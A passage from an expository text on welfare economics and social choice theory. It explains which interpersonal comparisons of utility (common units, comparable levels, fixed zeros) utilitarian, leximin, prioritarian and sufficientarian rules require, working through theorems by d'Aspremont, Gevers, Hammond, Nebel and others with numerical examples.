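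The general definition replaces oil with a "virtual commodity", a family of changes to the state of society, one for each amount t. Adding the amount t to state s gives the state φₜ(s). Adding 0 must leave the state as it is, and adding t and then t′ must have the same result as adding t + t′ at once. The commodity is a utility unit for a utility function u if u(φₜ(s)) = u(s) + t whenever the change is feasible. Caradonna and Raines call a profile of utilities interpersonally comparable if a single commodity is a utility unit for everyone.

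Choosing a unit in this way fixes a person's utility function except for an additive constant, so the origin stays arbitrary. Caradonna and Raines also show that the smooth increasing transformations guaranteed to keep a comparable profile comparable are exactly those that unit comparability allows. They then show that a planner must rank options by the sum of utilities if the planner faces only comparable profiles, uses only the comparisons that the common unit supports, and satisfies independence, strong Pareto and anonymity. The proof closely follows that of Theorem 3, but here unit comparability has a basis in people's preferences.

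Some profiles have no common unit. A common unit exists only if, at every state, some small change raises everyone's utility at the same rate. If three selfish people are dividing a fixed cake, every change that benefits one of them harms another, so no choice of utility numbers will give them a common unit. The range of states would have to include some with more cake for everyone. Even two people with identical preferences lack a common unit if one person's utility numbers are a curved transformation of the other's.

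This matters for policy analysis, where economists often measure a household's welfare in money, as the income it would need at fixed reference prices to be as well off as it is. These measures have no common unit. Caradonna and Raines give an example with three households and two taxes that raise the same revenue. The first tax falls on a good that takes up 80 per cent of the richest household's spending. Adding up the monetary measures favours the second tax, with a loss of 1.31 against 1.55 for the first. If we take logarithms of the utilities, a proportional increase in everything a household consumes provides a common unit. With that unit the first tax is better, with a loss of 0.65 against 0.88 for the second.

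Often there are several common units, and they can lead to different rankings. Suppose a lottery will give A and B the same prize: £0, £50 or £100. A's utilities for the three prizes are 0, 0.8 and 1, and B's are 0, 0.2 and 1. Lottery L gives the prizes probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and lottery M gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. A's expected utility is 0.74 in L and 0.48 in M, while B's is 0.26 in L and 0.42 in M. The table applies three of the units that Caradonna and Raines discuss.

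| Change that defines the unit | What the planner adds up | Total for L | Total for M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving probability from £0 to £100 | Expected utilities as given | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Moving probability from £0 to £50 | A's divided by 0.8, B's by 0.2 | 2.23 | 2.70 |
| Raising the probabilities of £50 and £100 by the same proportion | Logarithms of expected utilities | −1.65 | −1.60 |

The unit in the first row leads to relative utilitarianism, which ranks L higher. The second leads to a weighted sum in which B has four times A's weight, and the third leads to the same ranking of lotteries as Nash's product. Both of these rank M higher. Caradonna and Raines prove that, when a group's preferences over lotteries vary enough, the only common units are moves of probability like those in the first two rows, proportional changes like the one in the third, and combinations of the two.

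Caradonna and Raines do not claim that comparable utilities measure how much happiness people actually feel, and they accept that choosing between common units takes further economic or ethical considerations. One unit makes it consistent for a planner to treat two people's gains as equal, but another may make it just as consistent to treat one gain as four times the other. Since units act as weights, the choice of unit also decides how much each person's interests count.

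## Why does leximin need comparable levels?

Leximin never adds one individual's welfare to another's, so it doesn't need comparable units. It needs only the order of welfare levels across individuals, which stays the same when we apply one increasing transformation to everyone's welfare. In the example, leximin ranks x = (5, 4) above y = (1, 9), and it still does if we cube all four numbers to get (125, 64) and (1, 729). The utilitarian ranking can change under such a transformation. The original total is larger for y, 10 to 9, but taking square roots makes the total larger for x, about 4.24 to 4.

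Unlike the utilitarian ranking, the leximin ranking can change when we shift only one person's numbers. If we lower only B's numbers by 4, as unit comparability allows, x becomes (5, 0) and y becomes (1, 5). The lowest number is now in x, so leximin now ranks y above x.

Leximin ranks options by comparing the levels of different individuals in different options. According to d'Aspremont's *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings* (1985), John Rawls thought his own principle, which favours the worst off, had the advantage that we need only identify the least favoured person and find out what that person would rationally prefer. This is not enough in the example, because B is worst off in x and prefers y, while A is worst off in y and prefers x. We also have to know whether B in x is better off than A in y. If B had 0.5 in x instead of 4, the preferences and the worst-off individual in each option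 would be the same, but leximin would choose y.

### One pattern for every conflict

Suppose A is worse off than B in both of two options, but one option is better for A and the other is better for B. The four welfare levels then have only one possible order. From lowest to highest, they are A's level in the option better for B, A's level in the option better for A, B's level in the option better for A, and B's level in the option better for B. The vectors (4, 5) and (1, 9) fit this pattern. By anonymity, (4, 5) and (5, 4) are equally good, so the choice between x and y reduces to a conflict of this kind.

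The vectors (1.1, 5) and (1, 1000) have their levels in the same order as (4, 5) and (1, 9), since an increasing function can turn 1, 4, 5 and 9 into 1, 1.1, 5 and 1000. In the new pair, however, A gains only 0.1 from the first option and B loses 995. If welfare numbers carry information only about the order of levels, a rule cannot distinguish the two conflicts and has to decide them in the same way.

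The rule cannot rank (4, 5) and (1, 9) as equally good. If it did, it would also have to rank (3, 5) and (1, 9) as equally good, because they fit the same pattern. But then (4, 5) would be exactly as good as (3, 5), which violates strong Pareto. The rule must therefore favour either the worse-off individual in every conflict of this kind or the better-off individual in every one.

This is Theorem 4 of d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977). Its assumptions are independence, strong Pareto, anonymity, level comparability and separability. Separability matters when some people, the bystanders, are equally well off in both options. The function that turns one conflict into another also changes the bystanders' numbers, but separability lets us change them back without affecting the ranking.

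### From two individuals to everyone

Peter Hammond's equity condition applies when A is worse off than B in both of two options, one option is better for A and the other is better for B, and nobody else gains or loses. It requires a rule to rank the option that is better for A at least as high as the other. Unlike the Pigou–Dalton principle, it sets no limit on B's loss, however small A's gain. D'Aspremont and Gevers call this feature controversial in their 2002 survey.

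Hammond's condition, together with strong Pareto and anonymity, leads to leximin. For two individuals, the proof in d'Aspremont uses an intermediate vector. For example, (4, 5) is better than (1, 9) because strong Pareto makes (4, 5) better than (2, 3), and Hammond's condition makes (2, 3) at least as good as (1, 9). Such an intermediate vector exists whenever one option has a higher level in the worse-off position and the other has a higher level in the better-off position. Strong Pareto or anonymity settles the ranking in all remaining cases.

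With three individuals, we can use the condition twice to show that (2, 3, 3) is better than (1, 9, 9):

1. A gains 0.4 and B loses 6, so (1.4, 3, 9) is at least as good as (1, 9, 9).
2. A gains another 0.4 and C loses 6, so (1.8, 3, 3) is at least as good as (1.4, 3, 9).
3. By strong Pareto, (2, 3, 3) is better than (1.8, 3, 3).

Each small gain for A outweighs one other person's loss. Since we can divide A's gain into as many parts as we like, it can outweigh the losses of any number of people. Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, showed more generally that if a rule based on comparisons of levels satisfies independence and is equitable whenever all but two people are indifferent, it is equitable in the same sense in every case. This holds for several senses of "equitable", including the one that corresponds to leximin.

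In Theorem 5, d'Aspremont and Gevers derive leximin from independence, strong Pareto, anonymity and a slightly stronger equity condition, under which the option that favours the worse off is strictly better. They assume no invariance condition, so the result holds even if we know the exact size of every gain and loss, since accepting the equity condition already means disregarding those sizes.

Hammond acknowledged a debt to Steven Strasnick, who had reached a closely related result independently of d'Aspremont and Gevers. According to Wolff (2016), Strasnick wrote his Harvard dissertation under Rawls, Robert Nozick and Kenneth Arrow, and in 1976 published a formal proof of Rawls's difference principle. In terms of welfare, that principle becomes maximin, which ranks options by the worst-off position alone. Maximin treats (1, 5) and (1, 9) as equally good, which violates strong Pareto, and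 leximin is the version that avoids this. (Wolff thought something was wrong with Strasnick's proof, but the derivation above does not depend on it.)

Theorem 7 combines these steps. By Theorem 4, a rule that meets that theorem's assumptions either always favours the worse off in two-person conflicts or always favours the better off. The rule is leximin if it favours the worse off and, by an argument that mirrors the one above, leximax if it favours the better off. Theorem 7 adds only one axiom, minimal equity, which excludes leximax.

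d'Aspremont later restated minimal equity so that it requires very little: in at least one conflict of this kind, the option that is better for the worse-off individual must be at least as good. Suppose we choose (50, 99) over (1, 100), where A gains 49 and B loses 1. Few people would object. But under the other assumptions of Theorem 7, that single choice commits us to leximin, and therefore to choosing (1.1, 5) over (1, 1000).

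### What separability adds

This argument does not require separability when there are only two individuals, because there are no bystanders. With three or more, dropping separability allows other rules. One of them compares the middle positions first, then the worst-off positions if the middle ones are tied, and then the best-off positions if those are tied too. It satisfies strong Pareto and anonymity, and it uses only the order of levels.

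Suppose a third individual, C, has the same welfare in x and y. If C's level is 0, the middle number is 4 in x and 1 in y, so the rule ranks x higher. If C's level is 10, the middle numbers are 5 and 9, so the rule ranks y higher. The rule violates separability because C's level determines whether A or B is in the middle.

Strong Pareto, anonymity and level comparability imply that some position is a dictator, even without separability. An option with higher welfare at that position ranks higher, whatever the welfare levels at the other positions. d'Aspremont credits this theorem to Louis Gevers and Kevin Roberts, and compares it to Arrow's theorem, with a position in place of a named individual. Gevers proved that, for welfare vectors in which no two individuals are equally well off, there is a hierarchy of positions: a second position decides when two options are equal at the first, a third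 when they are equal at both, and so on. He gave a counterexample for vectors in which some individuals are equally well off.

Minimal equity is too weak to single out the worst-off position here, because a rule that starts from the middle position is not leximax and so satisfies it. Roberts describes a stronger condition, that individuals with lower welfare must get at least as much weight as those with higher welfare. This condition makes the worst-off position the dictator without relying on separability.

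### Two rules, one list of axioms

The table compares the assumptions d'Aspremont and Gevers use for the two rules. A premise is a condition the proof assumes, and "satisfied" means the rule meets the condition but the proof does not assume it.

| Condition | Utilitarianism | Leximin |
|---|---|---|
| Independence, strong Pareto and anonymity | Premises | Premises |
| Separability | Satisfied | Premise |
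| Minimal equity | Satisfied | Premise |
| Invariance under unit comparability | Premise | Violated |
| Invariance under level comparability | Violated | Premise |

The proof for utilitarianism need not assume separability because unit comparability already implies it. We may shift C's origin by any amount, so C's level cannot affect the ranking of x and y. Level comparability does not imply separability, as the rule that starts from the middle position shows.

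We could therefore use the first three rows as shared axioms and obtain either rule by changing only the invariance condition. d'Aspremont calls this conclusion "disturbing". Utilitarians and followers of Rawls take themselves to disagree about justice, yet here their rules differ only because of what we assume about welfare numbers. But the result does not show that measurement could settle their dispute, because each invariance condition excludes the rival rule by disallowing the information that rule uses. If both levels and units are comparable, both rules are available again.

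### Is leximin cheaper?

Leximin needs comparable welfare levels, while utilitarianism needs comparable units. Each kind of comparability carries information that the other lacks, so neither requirement contains the other, even though leximin uses only an ordering and utilitarianism uses quantities. d'Aspremont and Gevers understood why someone might be tempted to adopt leximin when welfare information is hard to obtain, but they considered the reduction in information "illusory" once we allow comparisons between individuals at all.

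They did not argue for this at length, and the answer seems to depend on where the comparisons come from. Sen's 1976 paper *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* mentions poverty programmes that assume anyone with a lower money income is worse off. This assumption orders welfare levels without a unit of welfare, and that can be enough to rank many distributions. Suppose two distributions have the same total income, and we can get from one to the other by transfers from richer to poorer people that never reverse their order. Each transfer then fits the pattern of Hammond's condition, so anyone who accepts the condition can rank the distributions without knowing how quickly the value of extra money diminishes as income rises.

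In other cases, units are easier to compare between people than levels. In an example from Caradonna and Raines, an extra litre of oil raises everyone's utility by 1. We can then compare people's gains, but we still do not know who is worse off.

Without a convention about income, comparing levels takes judgement. Arrow described a method called extended sympathy, in which an observer considers whether it would be better to be one person in one situation or another person in a different situation. Observers may disagree, and d'Aspremont reports Elisha Pazner's result that combining their judgements under conditions like Arrow's would make one observer a dictator. An observer who can imagine two lives well enough to rank them presumably also learns something about how much better one is than the other.

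Leximin has one practical advantage. To choose between two options, we often need only find the worst-off position in each and compare the two, whereas a utilitarian has to estimate every gain and loss. But because the decision may then depend on one comparison, misjudging a single person's welfare may lead to the wrong choice, however accurate our information about everyone else.

### Small gains and large losses

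Critics of leximin object that it gives absolute priority to the worst off. The smallest gain for the worst-off individual outweighs any loss to any number of others who remain better off. Theorem 4 shows how the lack of information about the sizes of gains and losses leads to this result. A rule that uses only levels does not distinguish large gains from small ones, so it cannot favour the worse off only when they have much to gain.

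One compromise would give this priority only to people who are badly off compared with the average. In their 2002 survey, d'Aspremont and Gevers report Bertil Tungodden's proof that one version of this compromise, together with strong Pareto and anonymity, implies leximin. In that version, the priority applies only to people whose welfare is below half the average in at least one of the two options. Nobody is that badly off in a choice between (4, 5) and (3.9, 6). But A is far below half the average in (3.95, 100), so the priority makes (4, 5) at least as good as (3.95, 100). By strong Pareto, (3.95, 100) is better than (3.9, 6). So (4, 5) is better than (3.9, 6), which gives A priority even though A is not below half the average in either of those options. The argument fails if the cut-off is a percentile, such as the median, instead of a fraction of the average.

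Sen defends leximin against the objection that it sacrifices large benefits for small ones. He argues that this objection presupposes information that may not exist. If we can compare only welfare levels, it makes no sense to call A's gain small and B's loss large. With full comparability it does make sense, and a defender of leximin has to answer the objection. In Sen's view, the hazier our notion of welfare differences, the weaker the objection.

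This defence does not cover the number of people who lose, which we can count without any unit of welfare. Sen finds it reasonable to favour the worse off of two people when we know nothing about the sizes of gains, but he doubts that one person's interests should prevail against those of everyone else in a community of a billion. He considers the step from two people to many the least persuasive part of the case for leximin, and the critic can accept that step only by giving a billion losses no more weight than one.

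Other reasons for favouring the worst off do not depend on missing information. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) gave reasons for maximin as a standard of equity and kept them independent of the cautious rule for choice under uncertainty that has the same name. Sen imagines an observer who knows the sizes of gains and still favours the worse off. If two people have welfare of 2 and 5 in one option and 0 and 10 in the other, this observer recommends the first, although its total is 7 rather than 10. The observer need not accept leximin. Adding the square roots of the welfare levels also favours the first option, by 3.65 to 3.16, but allows a large enough gain for the better-off person to reverse the verdict.

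## Does prioritarianism need a zero, a unit or both?

One prioritarian rule adds up the square roots of welfare levels. To apply it, we have to know who is worse off and how large each gain is, so neither level comparability nor unit comparability alone is enough. Full cardinal comparability provides both kinds of information, but the rule also needs a fixed zero. In the example, it ranks x = (5, 4) above y = (1, 9), by 4.24 to 4. If we add 10 to all four numbers, the options become (15, 14) and (11, 19), and y ranks higher, by 7.68 to 7.61. Adding 10 moves the zero without changing the order of levels or the size of any gain.

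### What full cardinal comparability allows

Other concave functions have the same problem as the square root. Prioritarian rules satisfy strong Pareto, anonymity, continuity and separability, and by Maskin's theorem, utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies these axioms under full cardinal comparability. Prioritarian rankings must therefore depend on the zero, the unit or both.

Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers proved a related theorem that does not assume continuity. As d'Aspremont and Gevers state it, the theorem applies to three or more individuals and assumes strong Pareto, separability and full cardinal comparability. It also assumes that for any two individuals there is a pair of equally good options where one of them gains, the other loses and nothing changes for anyone else. Anonymous rules meet this condition because they rank (5, 4, 0) and (4, 5, 0) as equally good. Only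 three kinds of rule are then possible: leximin, leximax, and rules that rank options by a weighted sum of welfare whenever the sums differ, with a positive weight for everyone. Anonymity makes the weights equal, and minimal equity excludes leximax. So a separable rule that meets these conditions has to give the worse off either absolute priority or none, except perhaps when it breaks ties between equal totals, whereas prioritarians want to give them some priority but not absolute priority.

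Giving up separability allows such rules. Suppose we count the worse-off position twice and the better-off position once, so that x scores 13 and y scores 11. Adding 10 to everyone's welfare raises both scores by 30, and multiplying everyone's welfare by a positive factor multiplies both scores by the same factor, so x still ranks higher. Roberts found the general form of rules that use only full cardinal comparability. They score an option by its average welfare plus a term that depends only on how far each individual is from the average, and that doubles when all those distances double. Dividing the scores in our example by three gives the average minus a sixth of the gap between A and B, which is 4.33 for x and 3.67 for y. Utilitarianism and maximin also fit the general form.

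Udo Ebert proved that a rule must use fixed weights for positions if it satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity, continuity and a form of separability that applies only among options that place everyone in the same order from worst off to best off.

Under such rules, the ranking of two options can depend on someone who is equally well off in both, as it did on C in an earlier example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) points out that this person might have lived in ancient Egypt. Derek Parfit, whose 1991 lecture made prioritarianism widely known, objected to average utilitarianism because research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to whether we should have children, and the same objection applies to these rules.

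Lara Buchak still defends rank weights. She imagines someone who has an equal chance of being each member of society and who gives extra weight to the worse possibilities. But a prioritarian in Parfit's sense cannot accept rank weights, because they violate separability. Separability expresses Parfit's view that a benefit matters more because its recipient is at a low level, regardless of other people's levels. He compared the badly off to people at high altitudes, who find it harder to breathe but would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

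### Deriving the two families

We can keep separability if we allow more information than full cardinal comparability does. To see how much more, suppose that g is smooth. The moral weight of a small gain at level w is then the slope of g there, g′(w). If g is three times as steep at 1 as at 9, a small loss for someone at 1 outweighs any gain for someone at 9 that is less than three times as large. How the rule compares small gains and losses therefore depends on the ratios of these weights.

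Suppose first that the zero is arbitrary. Adding the same number to everyone's welfare must then leave the ratios between weights unchanged. For example, the ratio of the weight at 2 to the weight at 1 must equal the ratio of the weight at 11 to the weight at 10. Each one-unit increase in welfare therefore multiplies the weight by the same factor. A function with this property is either a straight line, for which the factor is 1, or an exponential. The concave exponentials have the form −e^(−λw), with λ positive.

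If instead the unit is arbitrary and all welfare is positive, multiplying everyone's welfare by the same number must leave the ratios between weights unchanged. Doubling someone's welfare then always multiplies their weight by the same factor, whether their welfare goes from 1 to 2 or from 10 to 20. The functions that produce such weights are the powers of w and the logarithm.

Suppose both the zero and the unit are arbitrary, and let r be the factor by which the weight changes from 1 to 2. Going from 10 to 20 takes ten steps of one unit, so the weight changes by a factor of r¹⁰. But it is also a doubling, like going from 1 to 2, so the weight changes by a factor of r. Therefore r¹⁰ = r, and since r is positive, it must be 1. The same argument works for steps of any size, so the weight never changes. The function g must then be a straight line, and the rule is utilitarian.

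d'Aspremont and Gevers also report a version for rules that satisfy only Ebert's limited separability. The same exponentials, powers and logarithms appear, but each position has its own weight as well.

### Atkinson and Kolm–Pollak rules

Economists name the rules that use concave powers or the logarithm after Anthony Atkinson, who used these functions in 1970 to measure inequality. They name the rules that use concave exponentials after Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak. In each family one number sets the degree of priority, γ in Atkinson rules and λ in Kolm–Pollak rules. The last three rows of the table show the level that would be exactly as good as the given vector if both individuals had it.

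| | Atkinson | Kolm–Pollak |
|---|---|---|
| g(w) | w^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or log w if γ = 1 | −e^(−λw) |
| Weight of a small gain is proportional to | w^(−γ) | e^(−λw) |
| Ranking never changes if we | multiply everyone's welfare by a positive number | add a number to everyone's welfare |
| Information required | Ratio scale (fixed zero) | Translation scale (fixed unit) |
| Equal level as good as (1, 9) | 4 (with γ = 0.5) | 1.69 (with λ = 1) |
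| Equal level as good as (2, 18) | 8 | 2.69 |
| Equal level as good as (11, 19) | 14.73 | 11.69 |

Under the Atkinson rule with γ = 0.5, which uses square roots, (1, 9) is exactly as good as 4 for each individual, so the rule permits a loss of up to a fifth of total welfare to achieve equality. The limit is also a fifth for (2, 18), but it is less than 2 per cent for (11, 19), where the gap is 8 units, as in (1, 9). Under the Kolm–Pollak rule, the limit is 3.31 units per individual for both (1, 9) and (11, 19), and more than twice as much for (2, 18).

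Kolm illustrated the ethical difference with the French strikes of May 1968, which ended with everyone's pay rising by the same percentage. Labourers earning 80 pounds a month got a rise of 10 pounds, executives earning 800 got 100, and the radicals felt cheated. Someone who shares their reaction, and would feel the same about proportional rises in welfare, has a reason to prefer Kolm–Pollak rules.

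Kolm–Pollak rules depend on the unit as much as Atkinson rules depend on the zero. With λ = 1, x scores −0.025 and y scores −0.368, so x ranks higher. If we divide all the welfare numbers by 100, x scores −1.912 and y scores −1.904, so y ranks higher. In y, a small gain to A counts almost 3,000 times as much as an equal gain to B before the change, but only 1.08 times as much after it. Adler and Norheim, in *Prioritarianism in Practice*, describe prioritarianism as a family of rules that runs from near utilitarianism to near leximin, depending on the choice of concave function. With λ fixed, changing the unit is enough to move a Kolm–Pollak rule from one end of this range towards the other.

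Atkinson rules need only a fixed zero, and Kolm–Pollak rules need only a fixed unit. Prioritarianism is often said to need both, and this is true for every other smooth, strictly concave function. One such function is log(1 + w), which gives the same ranking as adding 1 to everyone's welfare and multiplying the results. It ranks x above y, by 30 to 20. Adding 20 to all the original welfare numbers reverses the ranking, with products of 650 for x and 660 for y. Dividing the original numbers by 100 also reverses it, with products of 1.092 and 1.101.

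### Adler's case for Atkinson rules

The legal scholar Matthew Adler favours Atkinson rules. Nebel (2021) explains why in *Utils and Shmutils*, a review of Adler's book *Measuring Social Welfare*. Adler accepts strong Pareto, anonymity, separability, continuity and the strict version of Pigou–Dalton, and only prioritarian rules satisfy all five.

Adler supports two of these axioms by appealing to people's claims. Each person has a claim to whichever option is better for them, and no claim if they are equally well off in both. In a Pigou–Dalton transfer, one person stands to gain exactly what another stands to lose, so if welfare levels affect the strength of claims at all, the worse-off person has the stronger claim. Adler sees no reason why the welfare of people without claims should strengthen or weaken anyone else's. Utilitarians will deny that welfare levels affect claims, so the argument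 may persuade only people already drawn to priority for the worse off.

Adler chooses among prioritarian rules based on how he thinks welfare can be measured. He thinks that it makes sense to say one person is four times as well off as another, but that welfare has no natural unit. Multiplying everyone's welfare numbers by the same factor should therefore not change the ranking of outcomes. Atkinson rules are the only prioritarian rules that meet this condition, and Adler rejects Kolm–Pollak rules because they violate it.

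### Lives below zero

Atkinson rules need a meaningful zero, and a common choice is the level of a life that is neither worth living nor worth not living. A life of unrelieved suffering would then have negative welfare, which Atkinson rules cannot handle. Negative numbers have no real square root or logarithm. Some other values of γ give a result, but the wrong one:

- With γ = 3, the function is −1/(2w²). It gives −0.5 for a life at −1 and −0.125 for a life at −2, so the rule favours making the first life worse.
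- With γ = 2/3, the function is three times the cube root of w. It ranks (−9, 0) above (−8, −1), so the rule favours taking welfare from the worse off and giving it to the better off.

Adler acknowledges the difficulty and could restrict the rule to cases where every life is worth living. Nebel replies that we can never be certain that every life will be. Adler evaluates a risky policy by its expected score, so even a small chance that someone's life falls below zero reintroduces the problem. We could instead set the zero at the worst possible life, but Nebel doubts there is one, since any life could contain more suffering.

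A third proposal is to set the zero separately for each decision, at the lowest level that anyone has in any available option. Suppose that A and B are equally miserable, and we can either raise both by 1 or raise B alone by 3. Measured from the lowest available level, the options are (1, 1) and (0, 3). If we rank options by the sum of the square roots, helping both is better, by 2 to 1.73. But if we add a third option that makes both of them worse off by 100, the first two become (101, 101) and (100, 103), and helping B alone is better, by 20.15 to 20.10. Adding an option that nobody would choose has reversed the ranking of the other two, so the rule violates independence. Relative utilitarianism had the same problem when we added an option that was worst for everyone. As Nebel points out, someone could manipulate a decision by adding options that have no appeal.

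These problems are not specific to Atkinson's functions. If welfare can be positive or negative, every prioritarian rule gives some rankings that change when we multiply everyone's welfare by the same number. Nebel proves this with four individuals, and he credits another proof to Brown (2007), in *Prioritarianism for variable populations*. Nebel's proof runs as follows:

1. By strong Pareto, (1, 0, 0, 0) is better than (0, 0, 0, 0). By strict Pigou–Dalton, (1, −1, 0, 0) is worse than (0, 0, 0, 0). So by continuity there is some loss m, between 0 and 1, for which (1, −m, 0, 0) is exactly as good as (0, 0, 0, 0).
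2. If doubling everyone's welfare makes no difference to the ranking, (2, −2m, 0, 0) is also exactly as good as (0, 0, 0, 0).
3. By strict Pigou–Dalton, moving 1 from the first individual to the third is an improvement, and so is then moving m from the fourth to the second. The result is (1, −m, 1, −m), which must be better than (0, 0, 0, 0).
4. By separability, step 1 still holds if the last two individuals have 1 and −m in both options, so (1, −m, 1, −m) is exactly as good as (0, 0, 1, −m). By anonymity, that is exactly as good as (1, −m, 0, 0), and hence as (0, 0, 0, 0). This contradicts step 3.

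The formula for prioritarianism shows why this happens. Because g is strictly concave, doubling a gain above zero adds less than twice the value, while doubling a loss below zero does more than twice the harm. A gain and a loss that balance exactly will therefore no longer balance after we double both. With the Kolm–Pollak function and λ = 1, a gain of 1 for one person at zero balances a loss of 0.49 for another. A gain of 2 does not balance a loss of 0.98, because the total score falls from −2 to −2.8. (A function made of two straight lines that meet at zero avoids the contradiction, but it is not strictly concave.)

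Nebel would rather reject the rescaling condition than the prioritarian axioms, although one could instead take the proof as an argument against prioritarianism. He argues that λ has its own unit, which changes along with the unit of welfare. If so, prioritarians could use Kolm–Pollak rules, which also work when welfare is negative.

They do have another awkward feature, which is that some losses to one person outweigh any possible gain to another. Suppose that λ = 1 and that A and B both have a welfare of 0. B's score is −1 and can never rise above 0, however much B gains. A loss of 0.7 lowers A's score from −1 to −2.01, so the rule forbids imposing that loss on A for any gain to B. Whether that is plausible depends on whether 0.7 is a minor inconvenience or years of illness, so we cannot assess the rule until we know what a unit of welfare amounts to.

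### How much priority?

The theorems do not determine γ or λ. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (Layard and Oparina, 2026) reports an August 2025 survey that asked a representative sample of 2,068 UK adults how much priority they would give the worse off. Respondents first rated their own life satisfaction from 0 to 10. They then judged how important it is to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point from each starting level, with the importance of moving someone from 2 to 3 fixed at 100. The table gives the median answers.

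| Starting level | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of one more point | 100 | 83 | 80 | 72 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 49 |

Layard and Oparina fitted an Atkinson function to the answers for levels 3 to 9 and got a γ of 0.48, so the public's rule is close to adding up the square roots of the levels. They show how such weights could affect policy with two programmes that cost the same. One moves 1,000 people from 2 to 3, and the other moves 1,500 people from 8 to 9. The second programme adds more points, but the first scores higher once the points are weighted, by 100,000 to 75,000.

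The figure of 0.48 is less precise than it looks. The 21 per cent of respondents who said the questions made no sense to them at all gave answers that imply a γ of −0.10, or roughly no priority. Among those who said the questions made complete sense, γ was 0.61. Layard and Oparina therefore think 0.48 may understate how much priority the public would give. They also compare their results with a study in which Cooper and colleagues asked 300 UK adults to choose between gambles over levels of life satisfaction. If moving someone from 2 to 4 counts as 100, moving someone from 8 to 10 counts as more than 50 in the survey, but as between 2 and about 13 in the gamble study, depending on how one combines the answers.

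An Atkinson rule also needs a zero, and Layard and Oparina use the bottom of the scale, "not at all satisfied". We can roughly calculate how much the choice of zero matters from the median weights at levels 3 and 9. The weight falls from 83 to 49 while the level triples, so γ is log(83/49) ÷ log 3, or 0.48, the same as their estimate. If we put the zero at 2 instead, levels 3 and 9 become 1 and 7, and the same answers give a γ of log(83/49) ÷ log 7, or only about 0.27. Anyone who uses 0.48 must therefore also use their zero. With a zero at 2, a γ of 0.48 would give a gain at level 3 about 2.5 times the weight of a gain at level 9, although the median answers make it only 1.7 times.

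Setting the zero at 2 would give negative welfare to the 4 per cent of respondents who rated their own lives at 0 or 1, and the Atkinson function would not apply to them. With the zero at 0, the function gives unlimited weight to the first tiny gain for someone at the bottom, but the survey had no questions about gains from levels below 2.

A Kolm–Pollak function fitted to the same two weights has a λ of about 0.088 wherever we put the zero, so being one point lower on the scale raises a person's weight by about 9 per cent. If the scale ran from 0 to 100, λ would be 0.0088. Atkinson's function does not clearly fit the other answers better. At level 6, where the median weight is 69, the Kolm–Pollak function predicts 64 and the Atkinson function predicts 60.

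### Can we measure gains independently of priority?

The survey told respondents to use their own understanding of what each level represents. Someone who gave less weight to a move from 9 to 10 than to a move from 2 to 3 might have thought that equal gains matter less at the top of the scale. Or they might have thought that the move from 9 to 10 is a smaller gain, and a utilitarian who thought so would give the same answer. Layard and Oparina assume that the steps are equal, and support this with evidence that when people answer the life satisfaction question twice, their answers differ by similar amounts at all points on the scale.

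The philosopher John Broome has questioned on similar grounds whether prioritarianism differs from utilitarianism. Suppose a prioritarian adds up the square roots of welfare. We can define a new measure of welfare as the square root of the old one, so that x becomes (2.24, 2) and y becomes (1, 3). A utilitarian who adds up the new numbers ranks every pair of options as the prioritarian does. If nothing makes one measure more accurate than the other, the two sides are describing the same ranking in different words.

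The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a rise from 4 to 9 on the old measure is a larger gain than a rise from 1 to 4, whereas the new measure counts the two gains as equal. If the size of a gain does not depend on how we think welfare should be distributed, at most one of these claims is correct. We should therefore settle the measure of welfare before asking whether equal gains matter equally. Prioritarians need evidence about the size of gains that does not rely on giving priority to the worse off.

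Parfit assumed that we can compare the sizes of benefits. Otsuka, in *Prioritarianism and the Measure of Utility*, argues that we cannot assess prioritarianism until someone specifies the measure. He considers the utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived from preferences between gambles. If a person's preferences satisfy their axioms, we can assign utilities so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. A gain and a loss then have the same size if the person is indifferent between staying as they are and taking an even chance of the gain or the loss.

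Otsuka argues that this measure causes trouble for prioritarians even when only one person's interests are at stake. Suppose a family must move before learning whether their only child will develop a disability, which has a probability of one half. The city has better medical facilities, and the suburb is a better place for a healthy child. The child's utility would be 20 if healthy and 10 if disabled in the city, and 22 if healthy and 8.5 if disabled in the suburb. The suburb has the higher expected utility, 15.25 against 15, so a rational child who cared only about their own interests would prefer it. But the expected square root of utility is higher in the city, 3.82 against 3.80, so the city is better under this prioritarian rule. No other child has a competing claim, and Otsuka concludes that it is permissible to choose what would be rational for the child to prefer.

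Prioritarians can answer that a gamble's value for a person need not equal its expected welfare. The child might reasonably avoid risks to their own welfare, and so prefer gambles with a higher expected square root of welfare. If 20, 10, 22 and 8.5 are amounts of welfare, the city is then better for the child too, and the conflict disappears. But the child's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is now the square root of welfare, so a utilitarian who adds up everyone's utilities on this measure will agree with the prioritarian about every option. The two views differ only if there is a further fact about how much welfare the child has that preferences between gambles do not reveal.

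Greaves (2015), in *Antiprioritarianism*, distinguishes two theories called prioritarianism. One applies the concave function to a basic quantity of welfare, which its defenders do not define in terms of anything else. The other applies it to von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, and prioritarians have increasingly turned to this version because it is hard to say what the basic quantity is. Greaves argues that the intuition in favour of the worse off does not support the second theory, because that intuition concerns benefits of equal size, and equal differences in such utility may partly reflect a person's attitude to risk.

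Utilitarians also need an independent measure of gains. If they add up the square roots of welfare instead of welfare itself, they unintentionally give priority to the worse off. Leximin does not face this problem, because taking square roots does not change who is worse off than whom.

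## What does a sufficiency threshold need?

Prioritarian rules vary the weight of a gain across the whole range of welfare, whereas the simplest sufficientarian rules vary it only at the threshold. How much information a sufficientarian rule needs depends on how it uses the threshold. The table applies four versions to x = (5, 4) and y = (1, 9). The last version adds up everyone's distance from the threshold, counting distances below it as negative and doubling them. In the final column, t is the threshold, b is a positive number, and every φ is a strictly increasing function with φ(t) = t.

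| Version | Threshold 4 | Threshold 6 | Threshold 10 | wᵢ may become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
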